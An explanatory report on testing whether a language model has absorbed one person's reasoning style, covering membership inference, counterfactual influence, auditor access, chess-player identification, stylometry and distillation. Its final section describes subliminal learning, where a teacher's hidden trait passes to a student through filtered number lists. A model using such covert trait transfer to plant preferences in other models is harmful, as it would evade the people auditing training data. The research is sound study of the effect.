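# Detecting whether a model has absorbed one person's reasoning style rather than their text

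## What does it mean for a model to absorb one person's reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on a large collection of human writing. Some of that writing, such as a blogger's archive, a judge's rulings or an engineer's code reviews, comes from an identifiable person. The model can pick up that person's opinions or habits of working through a problem without ever repeating a sentence they wrote. Researchers in stylometry (the statistical study of style), privacy and model interpretability have built tests that bear on whether this has happened. The tests measure different things, and much confusion comes from mistaking a result about one for a result about another.

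### How a model learns from text

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as good answers to questions or the recorded decisions of a few experts. One person's writing is usually a tiny fraction of the pretraining data but can be a sizeable part of a fine-tuning set.

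The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is so small that researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability. The loss is the negative log-probability averaged over the tokens, so a low loss means that the text was easy to predict. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so low-loss examples are on average more likely to come from the training data, as Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. But Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, notes that memorized passages tend to have high log-probabilities, but so do many passages that a model never memorized. In a rhyming lyric, for example, the earlier words largely determine the next ones.

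A model has memorized a training text verbatim if it can reproduce it word for word or nearly so. The usual check, which *FictionalQA* (2025) describes, splits a training passage in two, prompts the model with the opening and looks for the exact continuation. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), verbatim memorization often arises when the training data contains many copies of a passage, or when training fits the data too closely. Few people's forum posts or memos exist in many copies, so the check would probably find no memorized text from most people whose writing or recorded decisions are in the training data. That result should not reassure them much, because *FictionalQA* also observes that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing any document that contains them.

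### Wording, ideas and reasoning

Suppose two members of a housing tribunal, Adler and Brandt, hear the case of a tenant who stopped paying rent when the heating failed in January. Both find for the tenant and write nearly the same sentence: the landlord knew of the fault and did nothing, so the tenant may withhold the rent.

Adler started with the lease. She looked for a repair clause, found that it covered heating, checked that the landlord had notice, and considered how cold the flat had been only when setting the amount. Brandt started with the cold flat and the two small children in it. He asked whether the landlord could have prevented the harm, and read the lease last, to check that nothing in it ruled out his conclusion. If the lease instead made the tenant responsible for the boiler, Adler would find for the landlord almost at once. Brandt would have settled most of the matter before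 he reached the clause, and might well look for a way round it.

These two differ in their reasoning style, meaning which considerations they raise, in what order, and how much weight they give each one. Neither their prose style (habits of wording, syntax and punctuation) nor their verdict in the original case would tell them apart.

A document's ideas fall between its wording and its author's reasoning. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines them as what the author decided to say, including the document's claims, events and organization. Ideas overlap with reasoning style, because the order of the grounds in a ruling is part of its organization. But a reasoning style belongs to a person rather than a document, and it carries over to cases that the person has not yet seen. The written order can also misrepresent the reasoning, since Brandt may put the lease at the top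 of his ruling only because tribunals expect it there.

A detector can measure ideas separately from wording. Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector of AI-originated ideas by reducing a million web documents to paraphrased outlines and training a classifier on the outlines alone. They then had AI models write texts from human plans. When the plan was only a topic, the detector flagged 94.9% of the texts as AI ideas; when it was a full outline, the detector flagged 6.8%. Pangram, a commercial detector based on prose, still flagged 92.4% of the texts written from full outlines. People also wrote 50 stories in their own words from AI-generated outlines; the idea detector flagged 68% of these, and Pangram flagged 8%. These results separate human ideas from AI ideas, which is a much coarser distinction than the one between Adler and Brandt.

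*InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this idea in describing an "individualized reasoning style", where people reach similar conclusions by different routes. The researchers recorded one experienced player of Avalon, a game of hidden roles, over 30 sessions, along with the player's own commentary on whom to suspect and why. Eleven language models then had to apply a profile of that player's reasoning to new games, for instance by picking out the player among anonymized participants. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, relied on surface wording. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed early signs of following the reasoning itself. The models are now old and the study covered only one player, but it shows that a test meant to measure reasoning can end up measuring vocabulary.

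### Recognition, imitation and influence

Someone who says that a model "has learned how Brandt thinks" may mean any of three things, none of which guarantees the others. Recognition means the model can identify Brandt as the author of a text it has not seen before. Imitation means it can write or decide as he would when asked. Counterfactual influence means it behaves differently because his data was in the training set.

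Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that current models can often name an author from one unseen text. But a model might recognize Adler because she alone keeps citing a certain old precedent, and still be unable to predict how she would decide a new case. It might even recognize her without any of her rulings in its training data, if enough lawyers quote her and complain about her online.

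The evidence on imitation is more mixed. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites attacks in which open models fooled authorship-verification software up to 78% of the time, and a comparison in which the models did not emulate authors effectively. Both results concern prose style. A model can also imitate a person without having been trained on their work. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), the prompt gave the model a few samples of an everyday author's writing and a summary of what to write, so any success may come entirely from the samples. Similarly, a tester who pastes five of Brandt's rulings into the prompt and gets a sixth that sounds like him learns nothing about what the developer trained on.

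A person's reasoning can influence a model even when the model neither recognises nor imitates that person. If a developer strips the names from Brandt's rulings and fine-tunes a model on them, the model may give hardship a little more weight in every tenancy question. But it could not answer questions about Brandt, and it would rule like a generic judge if asked to decide as he would.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) measures a related effect in computer code. The researchers gave models the opening of functions from their training data, then ran the completed functions to see whether they behaved like the originals. They counted a match only if the text differed from the original and a comparable model without that training data failed to reproduce the behaviour. In a sample chosen for containing meaningful logic, between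 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified. The test did not require knowing who wrote the functions. However, the models had retained the logic of particular functions, which is narrower than a programmer's general habits.

### The counterfactual definition

Of the three claims, influence is the one that ties a model's behaviour to a person's data, and it has an exact form:

Influence(C, T) = E[ M(A(D), T) ] − E[ M(A(D∖C), T) ]

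D is the full training data, C is everything the contributor supplied, and D∖C is the training data without C. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model trained on D. T is a test of some behaviour, and M is the score on that test. E is the expected value, in practice the average over many training runs.

To see it at work, let T be 200 new tenancy disputes that Brandt has decided in private, and let M be the share on which a model agrees with him. Say that ten models trained with his rulings agree with him 71% of the time on average, and ten trained without them 66%. His influence on this test is five percentage points. The other 66 points are agreement that the model would have shown anyway, since many disputes have an obvious answer and many judges would give it. (The figures are invented.)

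The averaging matters because training is partly random. The network starts from random weights and processes its data in random order, so even retraining on identical data generally gives a different model, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. If single runs in the tribunal example vary by four points either way, one pair of models could show anything from a gain of 13 points to a loss of three.

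The formula adapts a definition for single documents from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). A document's counterfactual memorization is the expected accuracy with which models trained on the document predict its tokens, minus the expected accuracy of models trained without it. The paper also defines a document's influence on another text as the same difference, measured on that text. The contributor's version replaces the document with a person and the accuracy with whatever behaviour is in question.

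To measure even the simple version, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The ranking of documents became stable only when they compared groups of roughly a hundred models or more. An unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A notice about stock options, one of many built on the same template, scored 0.04. Where one document strongly influenced another, the two usually shared a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show influence between texts that are alike only in meaning, and the code experiments of Meeus and colleagues partly support this.

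The behaviour the formula measures depends on the test. If M is accuracy at predicting Brandt's next word, a high score may reflect his prose and topics. Only a test based on decisions, preferably ones where he and a similar judge disagree, can provide evidence about his reasoning.

A model can also score low and still reason like Brandt, because the formula measures only what his text added. Zhang and colleagues found that, among documents with near-copies in the collection, counterfactual memorization fell as the number of copies rose, because the copies remained when the document was left out. Similarly, if hundreds of judges reason as Brandt does, removing his text changes little, and his influence comes out near zero even for a model that reasons exactly like him.

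An average can also hide an effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a case where removing one training point barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, also object that an average over runs describes a training procedure, when the question is often about one particular model. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only a change in the data can change the result. The question about one particular model is arguably the better one for a contributor with a complaint about a specific product, though only someone who has the original training recipe can investigate it this way.

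### Reading a test's score

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most practical tests look for a sign that is easier to measure and return a score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a yes. The true-positive rate is the share of true cases that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of false cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random true case scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%.

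Summary figures of this kind can make a test look better or worse than it is. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple membership inference test (a test of whether a given example was in the training data) on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. When they allowed it only one false alarm per thousand non-members, it identified no members. Conversely, a test that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUROC barely above 50%, even though it fully exposes the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

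How far to trust a positive result depends further on how common true cases are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use a formula for precision, the share of positive results that are correct, in which p is the share of true cases among everything tested:

Precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

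Because running code is slow, Meeus and colleagues also had a language model judge whether two functions do the same thing. It reached a true-positive rate of 68% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 of 10,000 functions are real matches, such a judge would find 68 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so most of its positive results would be wrong. If 1,000 are real matches, 88% of its positive results would be correct. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% at that proportion before they call an attack reliable. Their review covers classifiers, and its conclusion that such attacks pose little threat to privacy may not apply to language models, but the arithmetic does. For a contributor, the relevant negative cases are matched controls, meaning people who wrote a similar amount on similar topics and whose data the developer is known not to have used.

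### Who wants such a test, and what they can see

Contributors have the most obvious interest in detection. They may want payment, an apology, or just to know whether a model has absorbed their reasoning. Desai and colleagues note that deleting their writing from the web does not change the weights of existing models. If a developer offers unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data, the contributor will want to know whether it removed their habits of reasoning as well as their text. Firms have a similar interest in their proprietary code. Meeus and colleagues warn that an audit that compares only text gives a false sense of security about the logic of a trading or recommendation system.

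Developers need to comply with privacy law and reassure customers. Auditors and regulators need evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's claims. According to Jebreel and colleagues, the American standards institute NIST and the British data protection regulator ICO both regard membership inference as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data.

What any of them can test depends on their access.

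| Access | What the tester can use | What becomes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and answers | Tests of recognition and imitation | Anyone, including the contributor |
| Probabilities | Log-probabilities of tokens | Membership tests based on loss | Some paying customers; users of models with public weights |
| Weights | Internal activations and gradients | Tests of what the model encodes internally | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
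| Training data and procedure | The contributor's documents and the training recipe | Retraining without the contributor | The developer |

Names for these levels of access vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls text-only access black-box, limited access to internals such as log-probabilities grey-box, and full access to activations and gradients white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean access to a deployed system's logs and prompts without any internals, which is what a company has when it runs somebody else's model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to training data and documentation "outside-the-box" and argues that readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing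 which access the auditors had.

Charnock and colleagues found that, in practice, external evaluators often have only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. Even token probabilities are scarce. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google's interface returns them for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI's returns none for the GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never offered them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists protected access to weights and the history of a model's checkpoints (copies saved during training) among the things companies could give auditors. Checkpoints would be especially useful here because they can approximate the counterfactual without retraining, as Meeus and colleagues did by using copies saved before the model was trained on the code in question as their reference models. A contributor has no such copy, and can only question the finished model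 and compare its answers with their own.

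## Do people have a reasoning style that can be told apart from their wording and topics?

A contributor can detect their reasoning style by comparing a model's answers with their own only if their habits of reasoning differ from other people's and carry over from one problem to the next. These habits are hard to isolate in text, because wording and topics alone reveal so much about an author. Chess is a better place to start, because a list of moves contains no prose and online platforms have recorded billions of games, each with dozens of decisions by each player.

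### Identifying chess players from their moves

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a neural network to turn a player's chess games into a vector, a list of numbers that can identify the player. The network reduces each move to 320 numbers, using the board before and after it. It then combines the player's moves in a game into a vector of 512 numbers, and the average of these vectors over several games represents the player. At each training step, the researchers took 20 games from each of 40 players and adjusted the network to move each game's vector towards its own player's average and away from the other 39 players' averages. The training data came from 16,181 amateurs, who had played 63.7 million games.

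The method is called few-shot because it can identify a new player from a small sample of games without further training. Given 100 games from each of 2,844 candidates and another 100 from an unknown player, it picked the candidate whose vector was nearest the unknown player's. It was right 98% of the time.

That figure overstates how well the method detects style, because players memorize openings and repeat them. A baseline that recorded only the first five moves scored 93%. When the researchers discarded everything before move 15, the network still identified 86% of players, while the baseline, now using five moves from later in the game, fell to 24%. The 86% is better evidence of a decision-making style, since by move 15 most players are facing positions they have not seen before. Differences in skill don't explain the result either. Among players rated close to 1900, accuracy was 92.6%,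 although narrowing the range also left fewer candidates to choose from.

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, later identified chess players with 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 candidates. They compare their method with earlier results on whole games, so memorized openings probably help here too. They also identified players of Rocket League, a video game of football played with cars, with 86.7% accuracy among 2,000 candidates. The data for that game include steering, jumping and boosting, so some of what identifies a player may be motor habits rather than reasoning.

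### Predicting a player's moves and mistakes

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, built a separate model for each of 400 amateur players. They started with Maia, a network that predicts what a typical human at a given rating would play, and fine-tuned a copy on each player's games. When the first five moves by each side were left out, a copy predicted its own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best version of Maia did. It also predicted its own player's moves better than other players' moves, by a similar margin. The improvement depended on the amount of data. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy was 58.0% against Maia's 52.8%, but for players with only 1,000 games, the personal models did worse than Maia.

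Five points may sound too little to identify anyone, but the advantage accumulates. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of moves and a wrong one 50%, which is close to the real figures. Over 4,000 moves, or roughly 100 games, the right model gets 2,200 right and a wrong one 2,000, while chance typically shifts each count by only about 30. In the experiment, the right model out of 400 came first 94.5% of the time over 100 games. The researchers also derived a number of moves, m, that is enough to identify a player with a chosen level of confidence:

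m > (24 / ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

Here n is the number of players, ε is the right model's relative advantage (0.1 for 55% against 50%), and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. For 400 players and a 10% risk, the formula gives just under 20,000 moves, several times as many as the experiment used.

The same arithmetic suggests that a tribunal would struggle to identify Brandt's model from his verdicts alone. Over his 200 private decisions, a five-point advantage means ten more correct verdicts, but chance shifts each model's count by about seven. If 400 judges each had a personal model, dozens of the other judges' models would probably match Brandt's verdicts as well as his own did. A detector would have to use the reasons he gives, which carry far more information than a verdict.

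The personal models identified players from their mistakes at least as well as from their good moves. They identified 98.9% of players from blunders alone, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, and 98.3% from all moves. A classifier based only on the size of a player's errors never got above 1.4%, so the models apparently identified players by which mistakes they made and where. However, the models relied heavily on early moves. Given only moves from move 15 on, they identified 55% of players, while the embedding method identified 95% of the same 400.

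An observer can see a chess player's moves but has to infer the reasoning behind them. Omi and colleagues inferred some of this reasoning by having models of five players choose moves in about 131,000 positions. They then used scoring rules from the chess program Stockfish to measure how each choice affected, for example, the danger to the king or the use of a pair of bishops. The measurements differed across the five models, which suggests that players weigh the same considerations differently. That weighting is one part of reasoning style as this report uses the term. The moves do not reveal the order in which a player thinks of those considerations.

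A model can also predict moves fairly well and still play unlike the person. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) therefore compares whole distributions of behaviour, where a distance of zero means that two distributions are identical. For the former world champion Alexander Alekhine, the distance between one set of his games and another was 0.051. The distance between his games and those of a general model of human play was 0.175. Fine-tuning the model on his games cut this to 0.129, and adding a search through possible continuations cut it to 0.100, which is still about twice the distance between the two sets of his own games.

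### Why grandmasters are harder to tell apart

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried their embedding method on top-ranked players, including grandmasters. It identified 30.8% of 408 such players among 2,157 candidates, compared with 3.9% for the baseline. That is far above chance but well below the 86% for amateurs. The drop may partly reflect unfamiliar data, because the network had trained only on amateurs and half of the top players came from a different website.

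It may also be that the best players really are more alike. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) tested several identification tools on ten elite grandmasters and found that none reliably told them apart, even one trained on 1,000 games from each player. Unfamiliar data can't explain that tool's failure, since it had trained on these players' games. The small number of players might, because the embedding method also does much worse when it trains on only a few hundred people.

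Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, claimed to have no style. On this view, a player's style consists of their errors and disappears as their play approaches the best possible. Others hold that many positions allow several good moves, and that style is a consistent preference among them. *Mixture of Masters* surveyed 50 players and experts, of whom 92% believed that playing style exists and 80% thought that professionals could be recognised from their moves. But when respondents had to assign each of the ten grandmasters one of four styles, such as attacking or positional, they largely agreed on only four grandmasters.

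The dispute matters to test designers mostly when they choose problems. If a statute allows only one answer, Adler and Brandt will both give it, and a tester will learn nothing from their verdicts about how either of them thinks. Cases are useful when competent people could defend more than one answer.

### Is a person's style stable?

Omi and colleagues split each of 50 players' games into groups that mixed dates, opponents and playing sessions, and computed a style vector for every group. Vectors from the same player were far more alike than vectors from different players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead divided each player's games as White into those that opened with the king's pawn and those that opened with the queen's pawn, but found that a player's two groups were, on average, as far apart as the games of different players.

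The two findings are compatible because a player can have a recognisable style overall and still play quite differently in different kinds of position. Groups that mix dates and opponents probably contain a similar blend of openings, so the differences between openings average out.

Linguists have long argued over the same question about prose, and they call one person's distinctive language an idiolect. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), courtroom work on authorship assumes that an idiolect is distinctive and that its features recur reliably across a person's texts. No single feature has to be rare, because the combination can be distinctive. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to other writings by Ted Kaczynski because he used all of them. One explanation, from the linguist Andrea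 Nini, is that people store language in ready-made chunks, and each person's experience makes a different set of chunks automatic. A reasoning style could be distinctive in a similar way. Many judges ask about notice, and many ask about children in the home, but few may ask about both in Brandt's order and with his emphasis.

Critics doubt that the individual is the right unit for studying style. The sociolinguist William Labov held that a person's idiolect only combines the varieties spoken in their communities, and that nobody speaks in a single style. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) concludes from this that a classifier may be detecting clusters of style that many authors share, with each author belonging to several.

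In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question on the prose style of 40,000 authors of Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia pages. They modelled each author as a mixture of one to seven styles and chose the number that best fit held-out texts. A single style fit best for only 21% of authors, while two to four styles fit best for 61%. The mixtures identified authors better than one average style did, so the variation within a person's writing is regular enough to help identify them.

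Yadav and colleagues also looked at when people write most like themselves. Novelists did so more in the middle of a book than at the beginning and end, where conventions are stronger. Reddit users who posted in many communities were harder to identify than those who kept to a few. Styles also drifted over time, and people writing on Reddit and in email became much harder to recognise within two years. Authors did not move towards the style of the person they were answering. The Wikipedia editors whose style was most consistent in articles were the least consistent on discussion pages.

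If a person's reasoning varies with setting and over time, one profile per contributor is too simple. Brandt may reason differently in a ruling than in an email to a colleague, and a model trained on his rulings from ten years ago may reason as he did then rather than as he does now. A tester should therefore compare the model with samples from the same period and setting as the training data.

### The structure of arguments in text

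There is much less evidence about how people structure arguments than about how they word them. Wang, Ferracane and Mooney (2017), in *Leveraging Discourse Information Effectively for Authorship Attribution*, studied something close to this by using discourse relations, which are labels for what one clause does for another, such as explaining it, contrasting with it or giving its result. They added these labels to a classifier that otherwise used only pairs of characters. On 50 nineteenth-century novelists, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, with 100 as perfect) rose from 95.3 to 98.8. On 62 film reviewers, whose texts averaged 349 words, it rose only from 91.5 to 92.0. In a separate test on nine novelists, the labels did not help with passages shorter than about 600 words.

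The way an author connects clauses therefore seems to carry some information that the spelling of the words does not, at least in long texts. But the classifier was already very accurate without this information, and a narrator who explains why a clergyman was respected is not weighing arguments. The labeling software also works from the text, so an author who merely uses the word "because" often could appear to explain things often.

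Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, dealt with the wording problem more directly. They used argument-mining software, which finds the claims in a text and the links between them, to turn each text into a graph of its reasoning. A neural network then identified the author from the graph. When the texts were paraphrased, or translated into another language and back, this method beat a text-based classifier by up to 27 percentage points. It beat the classifier by 19 points on texts from versions of the authors that were absent from the training data.

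The "versions" are possible because the authors were language models. The result shows that reasoning structure can identify an author after the wording has changed, which a detector of absorbed reasoning must be able to do. It doesn't show that human reasoning is as regular. A language model produces all of its texts from one set of weights, while Brandt's reasoning can vary from day to day or when a new clerk starts.

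A human version of the experiment could borrow from chess, where many people face comparable problems and leave a record of their choices. Several judges would decide the same set of disputes and write out their reasons. Someone else would then paraphrase the reasons, and a classifier would try to match each judge's rulings across different areas of law. The design would also suit forecasters who explain their estimates on a shared list of questions, and their estimates would show how much weight they gave each new piece of evidence.

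### Topic, training and community

If such a classifier succeeded on ordinary rulings that nobody had matched in this way, a sceptic could attribute the patterns it found to Brandt's caseload, genre or training rather than to a reasoning style. Brandt may talk about hardship because the tribunal sends him the eviction cases. He may put the lease first because rulings are supposed to begin with it, or look for a way round harsh clauses because his law school taught everyone to.

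Researchers can partly answer the objection about topic by hiding the words that carry the subject matter, or by testing on topics that were absent from training. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes work by Zhu and Jurgens, who hid such words in texts by 64,248 Amazon users and could still judge whether two texts had the same author, with an F1 score of about 79 out of 100. Yadav and colleagues trained on some Reddit communities and tested on others. The true author was among the top eight candidates 68.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% when they split the same authors' comments at random. Topic and community norms therefore explain some of the success, but most of it remains when the topics change. Both results concern prose style, and reasoning style may not hold up as well.

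Removing a topic is also harder than removing its vocabulary. In the chess experiments, the players' vectors still grouped by favourite opening after the researchers had deleted the opening moves, because an opening influences the positions that follow it. Similarly, deleting "eviction" and "boiler" from Brandt's rulings leaves arguments whose structure still depends on the kind of case. Giving everyone the same cases avoids this problem. But what a person chooses to write about, or insists on bringing up, may be part of how they think, and a strict control removes it.

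Controlling for topic does little to separate a person's own reasoning style from the style they picked up from their training and community. If Brandt and thirty colleagues learned the same approach from the same teacher, they will share it in every area of law. A tester can find out what is Brandt's own only by comparing him with those colleagues.

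## Can a model learn a way of reasoning without copying text?

Even if Brandt does reason differently from his colleagues, a model can learn his reasoning only from his written rulings. The clearest tests of whether this kind of learning happens use another model as the source, because researchers can collect as much of its reasoning as they want and question it again afterwards. Most of these tests use distillation, in which a teacher model writes out solutions to many problems and researchers fine-tune a student model on them.

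### A student that stopped backtracking

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K3 write out its reasoning for 40,000 chemical reactions. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on this reasoning, and its accuracy at predicting the main product of 5,000 new reactions rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. They also measured backtracking by counting how often each model used phrases from a fixed list, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider".

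| Source of the reasoning | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Teacher's traces used for training | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after training | 12.6% | 0.27 |

The student backtracked in every trace before training, but only about as rarely as the teacher afterward. The test reactions were new, so copying whole traces cannot explain the change. Two more rounds of training on the student's own answers raised the share of traces with backtracking only to 14.6%. A model can therefore learn a reasoning habit from training text and apply it to new problems.

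It is less clear where this habit came from. Aneesh and colleagues point out that they had asked the teacher for concise traces under fixed headings and had shown it the correct product before it began. Either could explain why the teacher rarely changed course, and the study does not separate their effects. The student may have learned the format the researchers requested rather than the way Kimi K3 usually reasons. A stronger test would train copies of one student on traces from two teachers given the same instructions and information.

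The student also failed to pick up one of the teacher's habits. When Kimi K3 predicted products unaided from a prompt that listed no reagent, it usually predicted no reaction. For reductions, 413 of its 445 wrong answers repeated one of the inputs. The fully trained student did this in only 6 of its 257 wrong answers, because its training data paired every reaction with the recorded product and an explanation of it. Judges' rulings have a similar limitation. If Brandt writes his rulings after making up his mind, a model trained on them may learn how he justifies decisions but not how he reaches them.

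Counting phrases is also a crude way to measure reasoning, and the researchers had not yet checked their counts against human judgements. The student could use phrases that suggest reconsidering without getting much benefit from them. When the researchers told it to consider alternatives, its backtracking phrases more than doubled, but its accuracy did not improve. When they told it that its answer was wrong, it abandoned correct answers 22% to 32% of the time, depending on the stage of training, but fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers.

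### Tracing a sentence to its source

A phrase count gives one figure for a whole set of traces, but Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to identify where individual sentences came from. They had a distilled model answer new questions, split its answers into sentences, and ran each answer through the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Each model's probability for a sentence is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the sentence's tokens. This average keeps long sentences comparable with short ones and helps when the models divide text into different tokens.

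Call the three probabilities T for the teacher, S for the original student and D for the distilled student. Using two thresholds, α and β, the method checks these rules in order:

- **Shared:** T, S and D all lie within α of one another.
- **Teacher:** T exceeds S by more than β.
- **Student:** S exceeds T by more than β.
- **Boosted:** T and S are close, but D differs from them, usually because it is higher.

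Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a sentence has a probability of 0.55 under the teacher, 0.30 under the original student and 0.60 under the distilled student. The method labels it a teacher sentence. If the original student had given it 0.50, it would be a boosted sentence, because distillation would have strengthened something that the student already tended to write. (These probabilities are invented.)

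Liu and colleagues applied the method to three distilled models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models analysed the question and planned an approach, and they appeared more often in correct answers. Boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers in two of the three models. Training on solutions chosen for their many teacher sentences, rather than at random, raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points in the main experiments, which suggests that the label identifies something useful in the teacher's reasoning.

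The boosted category matters for human contributors because a large model has already been trained on many ways of arguing. It may be able to reason from hardship before it is trained on any of Brandt's rulings, and the rulings may only make it do so more often. That would still count as influence under the counterfactual definition, although Brandt would not be the original source of this way of reasoning.

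The method can attribute a sentence only to the candidates it compares. Many strong models might assign a "teacher" sentence a higher probability than the original student does, and Liu and colleagues did not test unrelated models as controls. A human source creates a more basic problem because nobody can measure the probability Brandt would assign to a sentence. The nearest substitute is a model trained on his writing alone.

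### Models trained on one author

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate model for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. Each model was a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from scratch on 643,041 tokens of one author's writing, very roughly half a million words. The researchers held back one book by each author from training, then measured how well each of the eight models predicted it. They repeated this ten times with different samples and held-out books.

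For every held-out book, the model trained on that book's author had the lowest loss, so the method matched each book to the right author. Verbatim memorization cannot explain this, because the models had not seen those books. Recurring characters and settings might help, but L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson both wrote books about Oz, and the method still distinguished them. Models trained on Baum's Oz books also predicted one of his books set elsewhere better than models trained on Thompson's books did.

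To find out what the models had learned, Stropkay and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the text and trained new models:

- **Content words only:** with every function word, such as "the" or "of", replaced by one marker, the models reliably learned the patterns of six authors out of eight.
- **Function words only:** with every content word replaced instead, they did so for five.
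- **Parts of speech only:** with every word replaced by a label such as "noun" or "verb", they did so for three, and the average result across all eight authors was not reliably above chance.

Most of what identified an author was therefore their choice of words. Grammar alone added little that differed consistently between authors. The original text could still contain evidence of how an author reasons, because replacing words with grammatical labels also removes much of the evidence about an argument. A reader who sees only labels such as "noun" and "verb" cannot tell whether a judge is discussing a lease or a sick child. But such small models could hardly work through a legal dispute, and they were not asked to make decisions. The experiment shows that a model can absorb one person's prose style without having seen the test text, but leaves open whether it can absorb their reasoning style.

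### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same base model, and they fine-tune it on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

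Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explained this in terms of the models' activations, the values a network computes as it processes text. They measured the teacher's average activations with the cat instruction and subtracted its average activations with a neutral one. Adding the difference, called a steering vector, to a model's activations makes the model more likely to talk about cats. The same shift in activations slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers learns to shift its own activations in a similar way, and so acquires the preference too.

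Several interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift in the matching direction removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour. When an animal's vector could not change a model's stated preference, the preference for that animal generally did not transfer through numbers either. But Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector did not account for the whole effect.

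In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on one fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning, and thought the effect required an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

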